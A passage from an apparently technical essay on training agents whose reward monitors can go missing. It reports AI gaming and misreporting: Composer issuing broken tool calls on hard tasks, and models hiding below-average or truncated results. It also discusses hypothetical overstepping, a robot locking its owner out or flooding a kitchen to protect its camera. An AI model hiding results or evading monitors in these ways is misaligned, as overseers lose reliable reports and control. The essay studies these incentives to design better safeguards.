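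Dropping the sample therefore sets d = b, and if monitoring is free, the monitor incentive is r − b. If reports go missing at random, at the same rate for every answer, dropping samples only makes the updates smaller. It causes problems when the model's behaviour affects which reports arrive.

If b is an average reward, dropping the sample behaves like the average-reward default described earlier. Shifting the reward scale makes no difference, but the agent gains by hiding below-average results. Because b rises as the agent improves, even a very skilled agent gains by hiding them.

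### Hiding from the average

According to SemiAnalysis, most open-weight language models train with a variant of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt, often 16, and uses their mean reward as the baseline. It divides the difference between each answer's reward and the baseline by the standard deviation of the rewards, which changes the size of the update but not its sign. The mean includes the answer's own reward, which makes updates slightly smaller but doesn't change their average direction.

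An answer whose reward is missing is thus treated like an exactly average one, so any answer that would have scored below the group's average does better if its reward goes missing.

If the baseline is the mean of the reported rewards only, we can work out what training maximises. Let p be the share of answers with a reported reward, and let r̄ be the average reward among those answers, which is E[o·r]/p. The quotient rule gives

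∇r̄ = E[o(r − r̄) ∇log π(y)] / p

The right-hand side is the dropping update with b = r̄, divided by p. Training therefore increases the average of the reported rewards, regardless of p. A policy that reports a tenth of its answers and averages 0.9 on them scores higher than one that reports all of its answers and averages 0.5.

As in the earlier example with four actions, hiding the weakest results raises the average, which makes more results worth hiding. Suppose outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the agent knows each outcome before it decides whether to let the report through. At first it lets every report through and the mean is 0.5, so it gains by hiding anything below 0.5. The reported outcomes then run from 0.5 to 1 and their mean rises to 0.75, so outcomes between 0.5 and 0.75 are now worth hiding too.

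| Round | Agent hides outcomes below | Share reported | Mean of reported outcomes | Mean of all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing hidden | 100% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 12.5% | 0.938 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 3.1% | 0.984 | 0.5 |

A developer who tracks only the reported mean would think that performance had almost doubled. The share of missing reports gives the problem away.

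Real training would move more gradually than this. A dropped answer gets no update of its own. It becomes more likely only because training lowers the probability of reported answers that score below average, and some of that probability shifts to unreported answers. As reports become rarer, there is also less data to learn from, so training slows in every direction.

With pass/fail rewards, an agent that can see its outcome hides every failure in a single round, so its reported accuracy is 100%. If the agent can only judge its chance of success in advance, and those chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the table applies again with chances in place of outcomes.

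The group mean limits one kind of hiding because it compares answers to the same prompt. If the model fails a prompt nine times out of ten, b is about 0.1, and the model gains nothing by hiding a typical attempt. It gains only by hiding attempts that are already going worse than usual. With a baseline averaged over all prompts, nearly every attempt at a hard prompt has an expected reward below the baseline, so the model gains by avoiding being scored on hard prompts at all.

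### Answers that run out of room

Missing rewards are common in language-model training because developers cap the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in an answer. An answer that hits the cap usually stops before stating a result, so the grader has nothing to mark. Developers can count the answer as wrong or drop it from training.

*DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system for mathematical reasoning, argues for dropping truncated answers. Its developers at first penalised these answers, but argue that this punishes sound reasoning just for being long and can confuse the model about whether the reasoning was valid. Leaving the answers out of the update, which they call overlong filtering, raised the score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, from 30 to 36. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, includes the technique as a standard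 component.

Counting truncated answers as failures pushes the model towards shorter answers. In *PAEC* (2026), where truncated answers could not reliably earn a positive reward, the length cap cut off about a tenth of answers at the start of training, and this share fell as the model adapted. This pressure is a flaw if the developers plan to raise the cap later, because zero then understates what the reasoning would have earned. If users will face the same cap, an unfinished answer is worth little to them, so zero is close to its environment reward.

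He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested the alternatives. With pass/fail rewards and truncated answers scored 0, overall accuracy on a prompt equals the share of answers that finish, p, times the accuracy of the finished answers, r̄. At the start of one of their training runs with an 8,000-token cap, about 40% of answers were truncated. Counting these as wrong raised overall accuracy, but for the first 100 steps the gain came mainly from finishing more answers. The accuracy of the finished answers fell sharply before beginning to recover.

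To make training work on r̄ instead, He and colleagues tried two forms of dropping on a model with 7 billion parameters. One removed truncated answers from the update but still counted them as zeros in the group mean. The other removed them from both. By the result above, the choice sets the default:

| Treatment of truncated answers | Implied default | Truncation | Overall accuracy | Accuracy of finished answers |
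|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as 0 | 0 | falls | rises | falls sharply at first |
| Drop from the update, keep as 0 in the mean | p × r̄ | in between | rises | falls sharply at first |
| Drop from both | r̄ | rises | falls | rises |

If 60% of answers finish and half of those are correct, the three defaults are 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The results are in the same order as the defaults. In the last row, training raised the average reported reward while overall performance got worse, which is possible under the formula for ∇r̄. He and colleagues think this looks like a form of reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task better.

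Their data don't show how the model did it. It may have run past the cap mainly when it was heading for a wrong answer, as the drift argument implies, or all its answers may have grown longer once length was no longer penalized. Distinguishing these explanations would require letting the truncated answers finish and grading them.

Dropping truncated answers also brought no benefit at a limit of 32,000 tokens, where all three models had the same accuracy on the 2024 AIME. He and colleagues suggest this may be partly because the rise in truncation left fewer samples to train on. Counting truncated answers as wrong made answers shorter without reducing accuracy at the longer limit, and later training under a higher cap increased both length and accuracy. The researchers therefore did not drop truncated answers in their final method.

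In other results, the effect of overlong filtering depends on the token cap during training. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025), the benefit shrank as the cap rose to 16,000 tokens and almost disappeared at 24,000. In tests with a 64,000-token limit, the model trained without filtering gave shorter answers and did better, particularly on coding. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training techniques, reports a substantial benefit at 8,000 tokens. At 20,000, filtering led to longer answers and mainly removed samples that the model could learn little from.

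This pattern makes sense if dropping a truncated answer is equivalent to giving it the baseline, or average, score. Under a tight cap, many truncated answers were on their way to a correct result, so an average score is a reasonable estimate. Under a generous cap, more of them were making no progress, for example repeating the same lines until they ran out of room, so an average score is much too high.

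*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops only some truncated answers when training coding models. An answer qualifies if it hasn't already given a wrong result and its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, a simple test for repetition. Each qualifying answer is dropped with probability ρ and otherwise scored 0. The implied default averages ρ × b, where b is the baseline, so with ρ = 0.3 and b = 0.5, a qualifying answer is worth 0.15.

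Dropping every truncated answer made performance rise quickly and then fall, while answers grew towards the cap. Dropping only some was more stable than dropping all or none, and ended with higher performance. But Li and colleagues found that dropping 30% made answers lengthen about as fast as dropping all of them, so a lower default didn't reduce the growth in length proportionally.

### Broken tool calls

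A model can also learn to trigger the filter. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a case at Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on conversations with real users, turning their responses into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours.

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are instructions in a fixed format. At first, training discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never received a negative reward.

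This would happen on hard tasks in particular because of the baseline. Suppose the average reward across all tasks is 0.6, and Composer has a 10% chance of earning 1 on a hard task and otherwise earns 0. An honest attempt gets an average update of 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5, while a broken call gets 0. Training makes the attempt less likely, and some of its probability passes to the broken call. On an easy task with a 90% chance of success, an attempt gets an average update of +0.3, so breaking the call would be worse than attempting the task.

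Jackson and colleagues fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. If a broken call scores 0 in the calculation above, its update becomes 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, which is worse than the −0.5 for trying.

The developers give no figures for how often Composer broke its calls, make no comparison with a model trained without the filter, and don't say which baseline they used. Their post explains what they saw in a live product, so it can't show how strong the effect was. They also describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the incentive could produce them without any intent.

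They also report a second case, in which no filter discarded anything. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made to users' code, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The rate of editing would have dropped steeply if Jackson and colleagues hadn't noticed the change and adjusted the reward function. A broken tool call never helps the user, but they want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so counting every question as a failure would have been a poor fix.

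## A penalty for missing reward

Cursor penalized missing rewards by counting broken tool calls as failures. The general form of this fix sets the default d so low that the agent never does better with its monitor off. This works, but it also penalizes agents for outages they did not cause, and it can make the monitor worth far more to the agent than its task.

### How low the default has to be

Training credits an action with r − c when the monitor is on and with d when it is off, so the agent never gains by switching off if

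d ≤ the lowest r − c it can reach

If the household robot's worst accident earns −10 and monitoring costs 0.2 per step, d has to be −10.2 or lower.

The condition covers long plans as well as single steps. If the robot turns its monitor off during part of a plan, taking the same environment actions with the monitor on would earn at least d at each step where the monitor had been off, so the total return would be at least as high. This assumes that turning the monitor off affects only the reported reward. If covering a camera also opens a shortcut past it, the default has to be lower by whatever the shortcut gains.

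The lowest reachable reward depends on when the agent can interfere with its monitor. Carrying the plates quickly earned the robot −0.1 on average, but −10 when it dropped them. If the robot has to cover the sensor before it sets off, and monitoring is free, a default of −0.1 is enough to remove the gain from covering it. If it can cover the sensor after dropping the plates, the default has to be −10.

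The designer also has to know the lowest reward the robot could earn. Suppose the default is −10.2 and the robot finds a way to start a fire, which earns −100. Hiding the fire then gains the robot about 90. A cautious designer might choose a default of −1,000 to remove this incentive too, but lowering d makes the penalty's side effects worse.

Even at the threshold of d = −10.2, the agent is not monitor-indifferent. An action worth 1 has a monitor incentive of 1 − 0.2 + 10.2 = 11, so the agent keeps asking for monitoring after it has learned the rewards, as the agent trained with −10 did in the small grids. Each request subtracts 0.2 from the agent's reward, so with γ = 0.99, asking at every step forever lowers its discounted return by 20.

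### Protecting the monitor too much

Suppose d is −10, γ is 0.99, and the robot expects a return of 30 with its camera working. If the camera breaks for good, the credited return is −10/(1 − 0.99) = −1,000. The difference is 1,030, so training favours any action that saves the camera and lowers the return by less than 1,030. Flooding the kitchen lowers it by 10, so the robot could flood the kitchen a hundred times to save the camera and still have a higher credited return than if the camera broke. Yet a robot that has already learned its task loses no environment reward when the camera breaks.

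Many interruptions to monitoring are legitimate. The owner may want to clean the camera, replace it or turn it off for privacy. If a supervisor like the one described by Kazemipour and colleagues wants to leave the room, a robot trained with this penalty would gain by locking the door first.

The robot loses less return during maintenance than after a permanent breakdown because the monitor comes back. If its monitored return accrues evenly over time, an outage of n steps loses it a fraction 1 − γⁿ of what a permanent outage would. For ten steps, that is 9.6% of 1,030, or about 98. The robot therefore gains from a ten-step repair only if the repair lowers the chance of an immediate, permanent breakdown by at least 9.6 percentage points. Changing the penalty doesn't change this threshold, because it scales both losses equally. A repair that only makes the camera more accurate lowers the robot's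 return by about 98 with no offsetting gain.

Once the monitor is permanently gone, a negative default also gives the agent an incentive to end the episode quickly. A designer may want a machine to stop when nobody is watching it, but stopping can be dangerous in the middle of a task, such as carrying a pan of boiling water down the stairs.

### Outages the agent did not cause

Suppose a job in the cellar is worth 1, but the sensor there fails 20% of the time whatever the robot does. With d = −10, training credits the job with

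0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = 0.8 − 2 = −1.2

Staying upstairs earns 0, so the robot abandons the cellar. The job breaks even when 0.8 + 0.2d = 0, which gives d = −4. More generally, a job worth r with an outage rate of q is worth doing only if d is above −r(1 − q)/q:

| Outage rate | Break-even default for a job worth 1 |
|---|---|
| 1% | −99 |
| 5% | −19 |
| 10% | −9 |
| 20% | −4 |
| 50% | −1 |

The two requirements can conflict. The default d has to be −10 or lower to stop the robot from hiding an accident worth −10, but above −4 to keep it working in the cellar, so no constant does both. With a default of −10, a job worth 1 is attractive only if outages affect fewer than one attempt in 11.

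The conflict arises because outages are more common in the cellar than elsewhere. If they occur at the same rate q everywhere, an action's average credit is (1 − q)r + qd. Every reward shrinks by the same factor and shifts by the same constant, so the best action stays the best, provided the agent can't change how long the task lasts.

Such outages still add noise. Suppose one action always earns 1 and another always earns 0.5. Without outages, a single try of each shows which is better. With outages 20% of the time and d = −10, the credit for each action jumps between its reward and −10. The robot then needs about 925 tries of each action before the difference between their average credits is twice its standard error, compared with about five tries when d = 0.

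### Penalising only the losses the agent caused

One refinement is to apply the penalty only when the agent caused the outage. This was easy at Cursor because the model writes its own tool calls and is responsible for any invalid ones, but usually someone has to work out whether the reward would have arrived if the agent had acted differently.

Knowing that an agent caused a reward to go missing may not settle whether to penalise it. If a robot spills water and leaves the sensor's range to fetch a mop, it causes the loss of the next few rewards, since they would have arrived had it stayed. Penalising it would teach it to stay in range instead of cleaning up the spill. The designer has to separate losses that the task requires from losses the agent could reasonably have avoided.

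Attribution will also sometimes be wrong. Suppose a test attributes to the robot a share h of the outages it caused and a share f of those it didn't. Training applies d when the test attributes the outage to the robot and 0 otherwise. If monitoring itself doesn't lower the robot's reward, hiding an accident worth −10 brings no gain as long as h × d is −10 or lower. With h = 0.5, d has to be −20 or lower. If d is −20 and f is 5%, each outage the robot didn't cause lowers its reward by 1 on average. The cellar job is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, so the robot keeps doing it.

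When the penalty is just large enough to deter hiding, an innocent outage reduces the agent's reward by 10 × f/h on average. The cellar job is still worth taking if f/h is below 0.4. If the test can't tell the two kinds of outage apart, f = h and the job's value falls back to −1.2. The test therefore doesn't need to be very accurate, but it must flag hiding much more often than innocent outages. The relevant h is the one for the hiding method the test is least likely to catch, because training will push the agent towards that method.

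A constant penalty for missing reward discourages the agent from losing its monitor but gives it no reason to behave well once the monitor is off. However large the penalty, it is the same for careful and careless behaviour during an outage, and no attribution test can change that.

Cities seem to respond to a gap of this kind. Under the US Clean Air Act, some air-quality monitors are scheduled to run one day in six. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data and found significantly worse air on days when the monitors were off. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days. Because the schedule determines which days go unmonitored, a fixed charge for each of those days would cost a city the same however much it polluted.

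### Missing hours at power plants

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) also had to choose a default for its Acid Rain Program, which limits sulphur dioxide from power plants. A plant must hand over one tradeable permit, called an allowance, for each ton it emits. The plant measures its own emissions with monitors in its smokestacks, and when a monitor is down, it must still record a number for that hour. Recording zero would let the plant pollute for free. A harsh default here is a high number, because high emissions are the bad outcome.

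eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, the online text of the federal rules in 40 CFR Part 75, Subpart D, gives the values in force in July 2026. They depend on the length of the gap and on the monitor's availability, which is the share of the last 8,760 operating hours (a year of continuous running) with valid data. For sulphur dioxide, the rules are:

| Monitor availability | Length of gap | Value for each missing hour |
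|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | up to 24 hours | average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 95% or more | over 24 hours | that average or the 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
| 90% to 95% | up to 8 hours | average of the hours just before and after the gap |
| 90% to 95% | over 8 hours | that average or the 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, whichever is higher |
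| 80% to 90% | any | highest value in the last 720 valid hours |
| below 80% | any | maximum potential concentration |

The plant has to report the worst-case value only in the last row. If its monitor is reliable, it can take the monitor offline for a day of maintenance and report an ordinary value. This avoids most of the over-protection that a flat penalty causes. Frequent or long outages lead to harsher values whatever their cause, so EPA doesn't have to decide who was to blame for each gap.

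The rules also let a plant reduce the penalty with other evidence. If a certified backup monitor is running, the plant uses its readings, and those hours count as available. A plant with equipment that removes sulphur dioxide can report a lower value in the two harshest tiers if it shows that the equipment was working during the gap. That evidence is about what the plant emitted, so it is useful even if nobody knows why the monitor failed.

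Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), who worked at EPA, explain in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program* that the agency set the availability cut-offs using historical data on monitor reliability. Below each cut-off, the substitute values overstate a plant's emissions by more, which gives the plant a strong incentive to maintain its monitoring equipment. At the 2004 auction price of about $300 per allowance, over-reporting by 100 tons would cost a plant $30,000. A plant without enough allowances paid a penalty of $2,963 per ton that year.

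The cut-offs were open to dispute. EPA's *Acid Rain Program* (1998), a notice of proposed rules, describes litigation over the monitoring requirements that ended in a 1995 settlement. The settlement required EPA to review whether the cut-offs were appropriate, using data from 1993 to 1996.

*Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997) reports an average monitor availability of 96% in the programme's early years, with substitute values in under 3% of 5.32 million hourly records. An EPA (2021) analysis of substitute data found that plants had valid measurements for 99.4% of operating hours in 2015–2019. A separate EPA (2021) analysis puts median monitor availability in 2020 at 99.8% for sulphur dioxide and 99.9% for gas flow.

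These figures are consistent with the incentive working, but they don't isolate its effect. The rules applied to every plant in the programme, so there is no comparison group, and the monitoring technology improved over the same years. Plants also faced audits, regular equipment tests and automatic fines. Schakenbach and colleagues, who were assessing a programme they helped to run, credit the substitution rules and the strict quality checks together.

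High monitor availability also doesn't rule out that a plant uses the remaining gaps to hide high emissions. A plant can miss 438 of the year's 8,760 hours (5%) before it leaves the most lenient tier. Suppose its pollution controls fail for ten hours and its sulphur dioxide concentration rises from 200 to 1,000 parts per million. If the monitor is off for those ten hours, the plant reports 200 throughout. About 35% of the substituted hours in 2015–2019 had values that EPA considers unlikely to overestimate emissions much. Checking whether plants hide emissions this way would require comparing the timing of gaps with other evidence of emissions.

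### Monitors that go off before bad days

Economists have made that comparison for outdoor air quality, where the penalty for missing readings is much smaller. State and local agencies run monitors to show that their counties meet federal standards. Counties that fail face expensive requirements, such as pollution controls on existing factories. An agency can usually miss up to 25% of scheduled readings in a quarter. EPA ignores the missing days, which is equivalent to dropping the sample, so skipping a day with worse air than average improves a county's record.

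A county missing more than 25% of its readings also gets a lenient default. It becomes "unclassifiable", which EPA in practice treats like meeting the standard. But EPA can still find a violation from the readings it has, and for fine particles it needs only 11 days of readings in a quarter. An agency therefore gains little by shutting a monitor down for months, but it can gain by choosing which days to miss.

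Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, used air-quality alerts to look for this. Local agencies issue an alert when they forecast bad air, so the date of an alert shows when they expected a high reading. The researchers first examined a monitor in Jersey City that had been off for 13 days around the 2013 "Bridgegate" traffic jam, which officials caused by closing lanes to a busy bridge as political retribution. The EPA investigated and blamed an equipment malfunction.

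Over 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, the Jersey City monitor's reporting rate fell from 88% to about 78% in the week around an alert. On the alert day, it was about 28 percentage points below normal. When Mu and colleagues moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times, only 1.4% of the shuffles produced a change as large as the one for the week. The sample is small, though, and a 28-point drop over 21 alerts amounts to about six extra missing days.

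They repeated the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties, using data from 2004 to 2015. It flagged 11.7% of them, or about 159, compared with about 68 expected by chance. The excess came from monitors that reported less around alerts, and the unflagged monitors showed no drop on average. Fourteen metropolitan areas contained 60% of the flagged monitors. In the Phoenix area, the test flagged 23 of 86 monitors. Monitors in counties that had violated the standards were 6.6 percentage points more likely to be flagged, as the incentive would lead us to expect.

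Mu and colleagues also estimated the missing fine-particle readings, once from nearby monitors and once from a model that uses satellite data. At flagged monitors, the missing days included more high-pollution days than the reported days did, while at other monitors the two sets looked alike. The estimated number of unreported days above the daily limit was modest, at about 0.8 a year for each flagged monitor.

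The pattern doesn't prove that anyone hid a bad reading. EPA officials suggested to the researchers that agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Models trained on weather data could not predict which days would be missing, which counts against weather as an explanation. The test also can't identify which monitors were flagged by chance, and it covers only counties that issue alerts. Still, a maintenance shutdown on the dirtiest days biases the record as much as one meant to hide pollution.

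The paper models an agency that chooses which readings to report. This agency reports everything only if the penalty for its first missing reading is at least the cost of taking the reading plus the fine for one more violation. If the penalty is −d and the fine is −r, this is d ≤ r − c again. Mu and colleagues assume that penalties start small and grow with each further gap, because regulators tend to tolerate a few. If so, agencies will usually leave some violations unreported. Penalties under the power-plant rules grow in a similar way, so the model suggests that plants have a reason to use their lenient hours when emissions are highest.

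Mu and colleagues nevertheless point to the power-plant rules as a successful remedy. They cite the paper by Schakenbach and colleagues for that success, so they don't independently confirm it. The contrast between the two programmes isn't a controlled comparison either, since in one companies measure their own smokestacks and in the other governments measure the air over a city.

### Penalties and false readings

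A penalty for missing reward also makes a false report more attractive than no report. With d = 0 and free monitoring, the robot gains 10 whether it hides a −10 accident or makes a sensor report 0. With d = −10, hiding the accident gains nothing, but the false report still gains 10. A correctly set penalty may therefore lead the robot to replace missing rewards, which are marked as ⊥, with false rewards that are unmarked.

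A monitor can keep running and still give misleading readings, as pollution monitors in China did. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, studied a reform that moved monitoring stations from local governments to outside firms chosen by the central government. Local governments then bought more from the firms that monitored them. According to the paper's slides, the probability of such a contract rose by 16.6 percentage points from a base of 12.5%. After the contracts, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6% while satellite measures didn't change. The slides also report weaker enforcement around the stations. The study doesn't test a penalty for missing readings, so it can't show how often one would lead to false reports.

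The US power-plant rules use separate checks to try to catch false readings. Schakenbach and colleagues describe regular comparisons between each plant's monitor and a reference method. If the monitor reads consistently low, the plant must apply a correction that raises its reported emissions. EPA also searches the data for inconsistencies, such as a poor match between the heat a plant uses and the electricity it generates.

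### How companies and governments differ from a trained policy

A power company can read the rules and buy a spare monitor to avoid a charge it has never incurred. But a learning agent responds to a penalty only after training has applied it, or applied something similar enough for the agent to generalise. If the robot's camera never fails during training, a default of −10 doesn't teach the robot to leave the camera alone or to guard it.

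On the other hand, training can repeat a situation thousands of times and reinforce a gain that a plant manager would never notice or bother with. The lack of a suspicious pattern at most air-quality monitors is therefore weak evidence about how often a trained agent would hide bad results. State agencies also contain people with different interests, and the staff who maintain a monitor aren't personally penalized for a violation, whereas a trained policy's updates depend directly on the credited return.

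Companies also have reasons to comply beyond the substitution rules. A representative of each plant certifies its data under threat of a fine or imprisonment. Schakenbach and colleagues say that the vast majority of owners and operators want to do the right thing, and that most problems come from misunderstanding the rules. A designer can't assume that a trained policy will have such motives unless training has produced them.

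Plants in unusual situations can also petition EPA for an exception. EPA answers several of these petitions a month, so it can handle hard cases without weakening the default for other plants. Training applies its default automatically, often far too many times for a person to review each case.

The power plant and the robot also differ in how they can protect a monitor. The plant's practical options are maintenance and spare equipment, both of which EPA wants. The robot can keep its camera on by cleaning the lens or by locking the owner out, and under a flat penalty it gets the same credit for either.

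## Estimates from a reward model

Once the monitor is off, a flat penalty gives careful and careless behaviour the same reward. To distinguish them, a designer can estimate each missing reward from earlier rewards. If the household robot received −10 for spilling water in front of its owner, training can assign −10 to the same spill in an empty house.

The estimates come from a reward model, a function learned from observed rewards that predicts the reward of a state and action. The simplest is a table of the average observed reward for each state and action. Of the methods Parisi and colleagues tried for handling missing rewards, only the one with a reward model learned an optimal policy on all three of their 3×3 grids.

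### The algorithm

For each environment state sᵉ and action aᵉ, the training procedure keeps a count N of the rewards reported so far and their mean, R̂. When the monitor reports a reward rᵉ, both entries change:

N ← N + 1

R̂ ← ((N − 1) × R̂ + rᵉ) / N

When the monitor returns ⊥, both stay as they are. The Q-table changes at every step, whether or not a reward arrived:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q(s, a) + α × (R̂ + rᵐ + γ × highest Q-value in the next state)

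Here s and a include the monitor's state and action. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one update moves the Q-value.

The robot that carries plates quickly earns 1 if it succeeds and −10 if it drops them. After three monitored trips with rewards of 1, 1 and −10, R̂ is −8/3 (about −2.67). If the fourth trip is unmonitored, training uses −2.67 as its reward and leaves the mean unchanged. The true average is −0.1, so the estimate is poor, but more monitored trips will improve it.

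Parisi and colleagues index the reward table by the environment's state and action only. A spill therefore has the same entry whether it happens in front of the owner or in an empty house. The Q-table also includes the monitor's state and action, because the agent has to learn the penalty for monitoring and which of its actions switch the monitor on or off.

Both rewards also go into a single Q-table. The two-table method, which kept them apart, failed on the Button grid. With R̂ and rᵐ in the same target, a detour to the button gets credit for the monitoring penalties it avoids, and the agent learns to switch the monitor off on its way to the goal.

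### The estimate cancels out

For a given environment action, the targets with the monitor on and off are now

monitor on: R̂ + rᵐ(on) + γV

monitor off: R̂ + rᵐ(off) + γV

The two R̂ terms are equal, so the monitor incentive is the difference in monitor rewards, which is part of the task. When monitoring is free, the agent is monitor-indifferent. This holds even if R̂ is badly wrong, because the same error appears in both terms.

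R̂ varies from action to action along with the rewards, unlike a constant default. In the example with states A, B and C, once the reward for each move has been reported once, training credits the A–B loop with 2 − 10 = −8 and the B–C loop with 0, regardless of how the agent sets its monitor.

Hiding an accident afterwards doesn't help the robot either. If it drops the plates and covers the sensor before the crash registers, training looks up the reward for having just broken the plates. The robot still gets −10, provided a monitor has reported that reward before.

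The cancellation depends on using R̂ at monitored steps too. Parisi and colleagues describe the method in prose as replacing ⊥ with a prediction, but their equations use R̂ at every step. A programmer who followed the prose would use the reported reward when there is one and R̂ otherwise. The average monitor incentive would then be E[rᵉ] − R̂ when monitoring is free. If the robot's first monitored trip with the plates succeeded, R̂ would be 1 and the incentive −0.1 − 1 = −1.1. Training would then favour making the trip unmonitored, so the robot would stop receiving the reports that could correct R̂.

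### Why the algorithm converges

The proof by Parisi and colleagues assumes the conditions given earlier: finitely many states and actions, a truthful and ergodic monitor, and an agent that can return to every state.

The agent must also keep trying every action forever, while the share of actions it chooses at random shrinks towards zero. Its learning rates must add up to infinity so that the updates can overcome any starting value, and their squares must have a finite sum so that random noise averages out. The rates 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both requirements.

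The argument has four steps.

1. An agent that explores forever visits every combination of states and actions infinitely often. The monitor therefore reports the reward for every environment state and action infinitely often, and each report is the true reward.

2. R̂ is then the mean of an ever-growing number of true rewards for the same state and action, so it approaches their expected value, E[rᵉ]. (Parisi and colleagues cite the central limit theorem here, but the law of large numbers is the result that gives this.) The step also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to report good and bad outcomes of the same action, since selectively missing reports would shift the mean.

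3. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. As R̂ approaches E[rᵉ] everywhere, the return computed from R̂ + rᵐ therefore approaches the true return of rᵉ + rᵐ.

4. In the limit, the update is the ordinary Q-learning update with the true average rewards. Existing proofs show that Q-learning converges to the Q-values of an optimal policy, and as the random choices die away, the agent follows that policy.

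We can put a number on the third step. If every entry of R̂ is within ε of the truth, the estimated return of any policy is off by at most

ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the reward table can shift a return by as much as 1. Small errors in R̂ can therefore matter a good deal in long tasks, especially when they all have the same sign.

The theorem doesn't cover a camera that the robot can break permanently, because the robot could never return to a state with a working camera. If the camera is intact again at the start of each episode, the theorem can still apply. The proof also doesn't limit accidents during learning. The robot has to flood the kitchen while a monitor is on before the table can hold −10 for a flooded kitchen, and the condition of endless exploration makes it do so repeatedly.

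### The price in extra steps

Learning from only some of the rewards takes longer. Parisi and colleagues counted the average number of steps to an optimal policy, shown here next to the earlier figures for the agent that saw every reward:

| Grid | Agent that sees every reward | Agent with a reward model | Extra steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 97 | 160 | 63 |
| Penalty | 353 | 445 | 92 |
| Button | 612 | 662 | 50 |

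The number of extra steps doesn't grow with the difficulty of the grid, so the relative increase falls from 65% on the Simple grid to 8% on the Button grid. These rewards never vary, though, so a single report fills in each entry exactly.

Parisi and colleagues also ran versions in which every environment reward had random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. In these versions, the agent that saw every reward learned up to twice as fast. The gap was even larger for monitors with more states and more complicated behaviour.

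Even a little noise can keep an agent from entering the goal. An agent next to the goal can enter it now for a return of 1, or make a useless move first and enter it one step later for a return of 0.99. If R̂ for the useless move is more than 0.01 too high, waiting looks better, and it will look better again at the next step. The mean of n reports has a standard error of 0.05/√n, so it takes 25 reports of that one move to reduce the error to 0.01.

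### From tables to neural networks

A table holds no information about a state and action that the monitor has never reported on. Parisi and colleagues give the example of a robot whose owner watches it wash dishes, but which no one ever monitors while it waters plants. Ideally, the robot would learn from washing dishes that spilling water is bad and apply this to the plants. That requires a reward model that can generalise to new situations from similar ones.

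Mohammedalamen and Bowling tested such a model in the 2026 journal version of their paper, using a simulated plant-watering robot. The robot moves around a 10×10 grid with eight plants, all fully dry at the start. Watering a dry or partly dry plant earns 1, watering a wet one earns −1, and spilling water on the floor earns −0.2. Each plant needs two waterings to become wet, and at each step there is a 5% chance that one of the plants dries out a little. An episode lasts 100 steps.

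The grid has more than 10²¹ possible states, far too many for a table, so Mohammedalamen and Bowling trained two neural networks at the same time. One predicts the environment reward from the environment's state and action, and learns only from reported rewards. The other estimates Q-values from these predictions, and its inputs include the monitor's state.

In the first experiment, called the binary monitor, the robot chooses at each step whether to ask for monitoring. Asking reveals the reward but carries a penalty of 0.2. The best policy is to water the plants without asking, but the robot has to ask early on to learn how. The agent with the reward model soon stopped asking, and its return came close to optimal. An agent with a default of zero and an agent that dropped unobserved rewards both did worse, although each used the same kind of network and Mohammedalamen and Bowling tuned each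 one separately.

After about 6 million training steps, the reward-model agent's return fell and it began asking for monitoring again. Asking always lowers the credited reward by 0.2, so the default can't explain the change. Mohammedalamen and Bowling suspect plasticity loss, in which a network gradually becomes less able to learn. Removing the monitor's state from the reward model corrects the incentive, but the Q-network still has to learn that incentive and retain it.

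### A conflict over which agent asks

In the small grids, the comparison agent with a default of zero asked for monitoring only where it would see a positive reward, and the one that dropped unobserved rewards asked at every step. Puzzlingly, Mohammedalamen and Bowling report the reverse, with the zero-default agent asking constantly and the dropping agent asking only when watering. The 2025 preprint also describes the agents this way.

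The earlier formula predicts the tabular pattern. With a default of zero, training credits each action with max(r − 0.2, 0). Watering a dry plant is worth 0.8 with the monitor on, and every other action is worth most with it off. A neural network might behave differently from a table, so the tabular result alone doesn't show that the text is wrong.

However, the paper's appendix gives the area under each agent's training curve, which measures the reward it collected during training. These areas seem to be on the scale of one episode's total reward. An episode has 16 waterings available at the start and up to about 5 more as the plants dry out, for a maximum of about 21. The reward-model agent's area is 20. Asking at all 100 steps would subtract 20 from the total, while asking only for about 20 useful waterings would subtract 4.

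| Agent | Area under training curve | Expected if it always asks | Expected if it asks only when watering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default of zero | 14.27 | about 0 | about 16 |
| Dropping | −0.96 | about 0 | about 16 |

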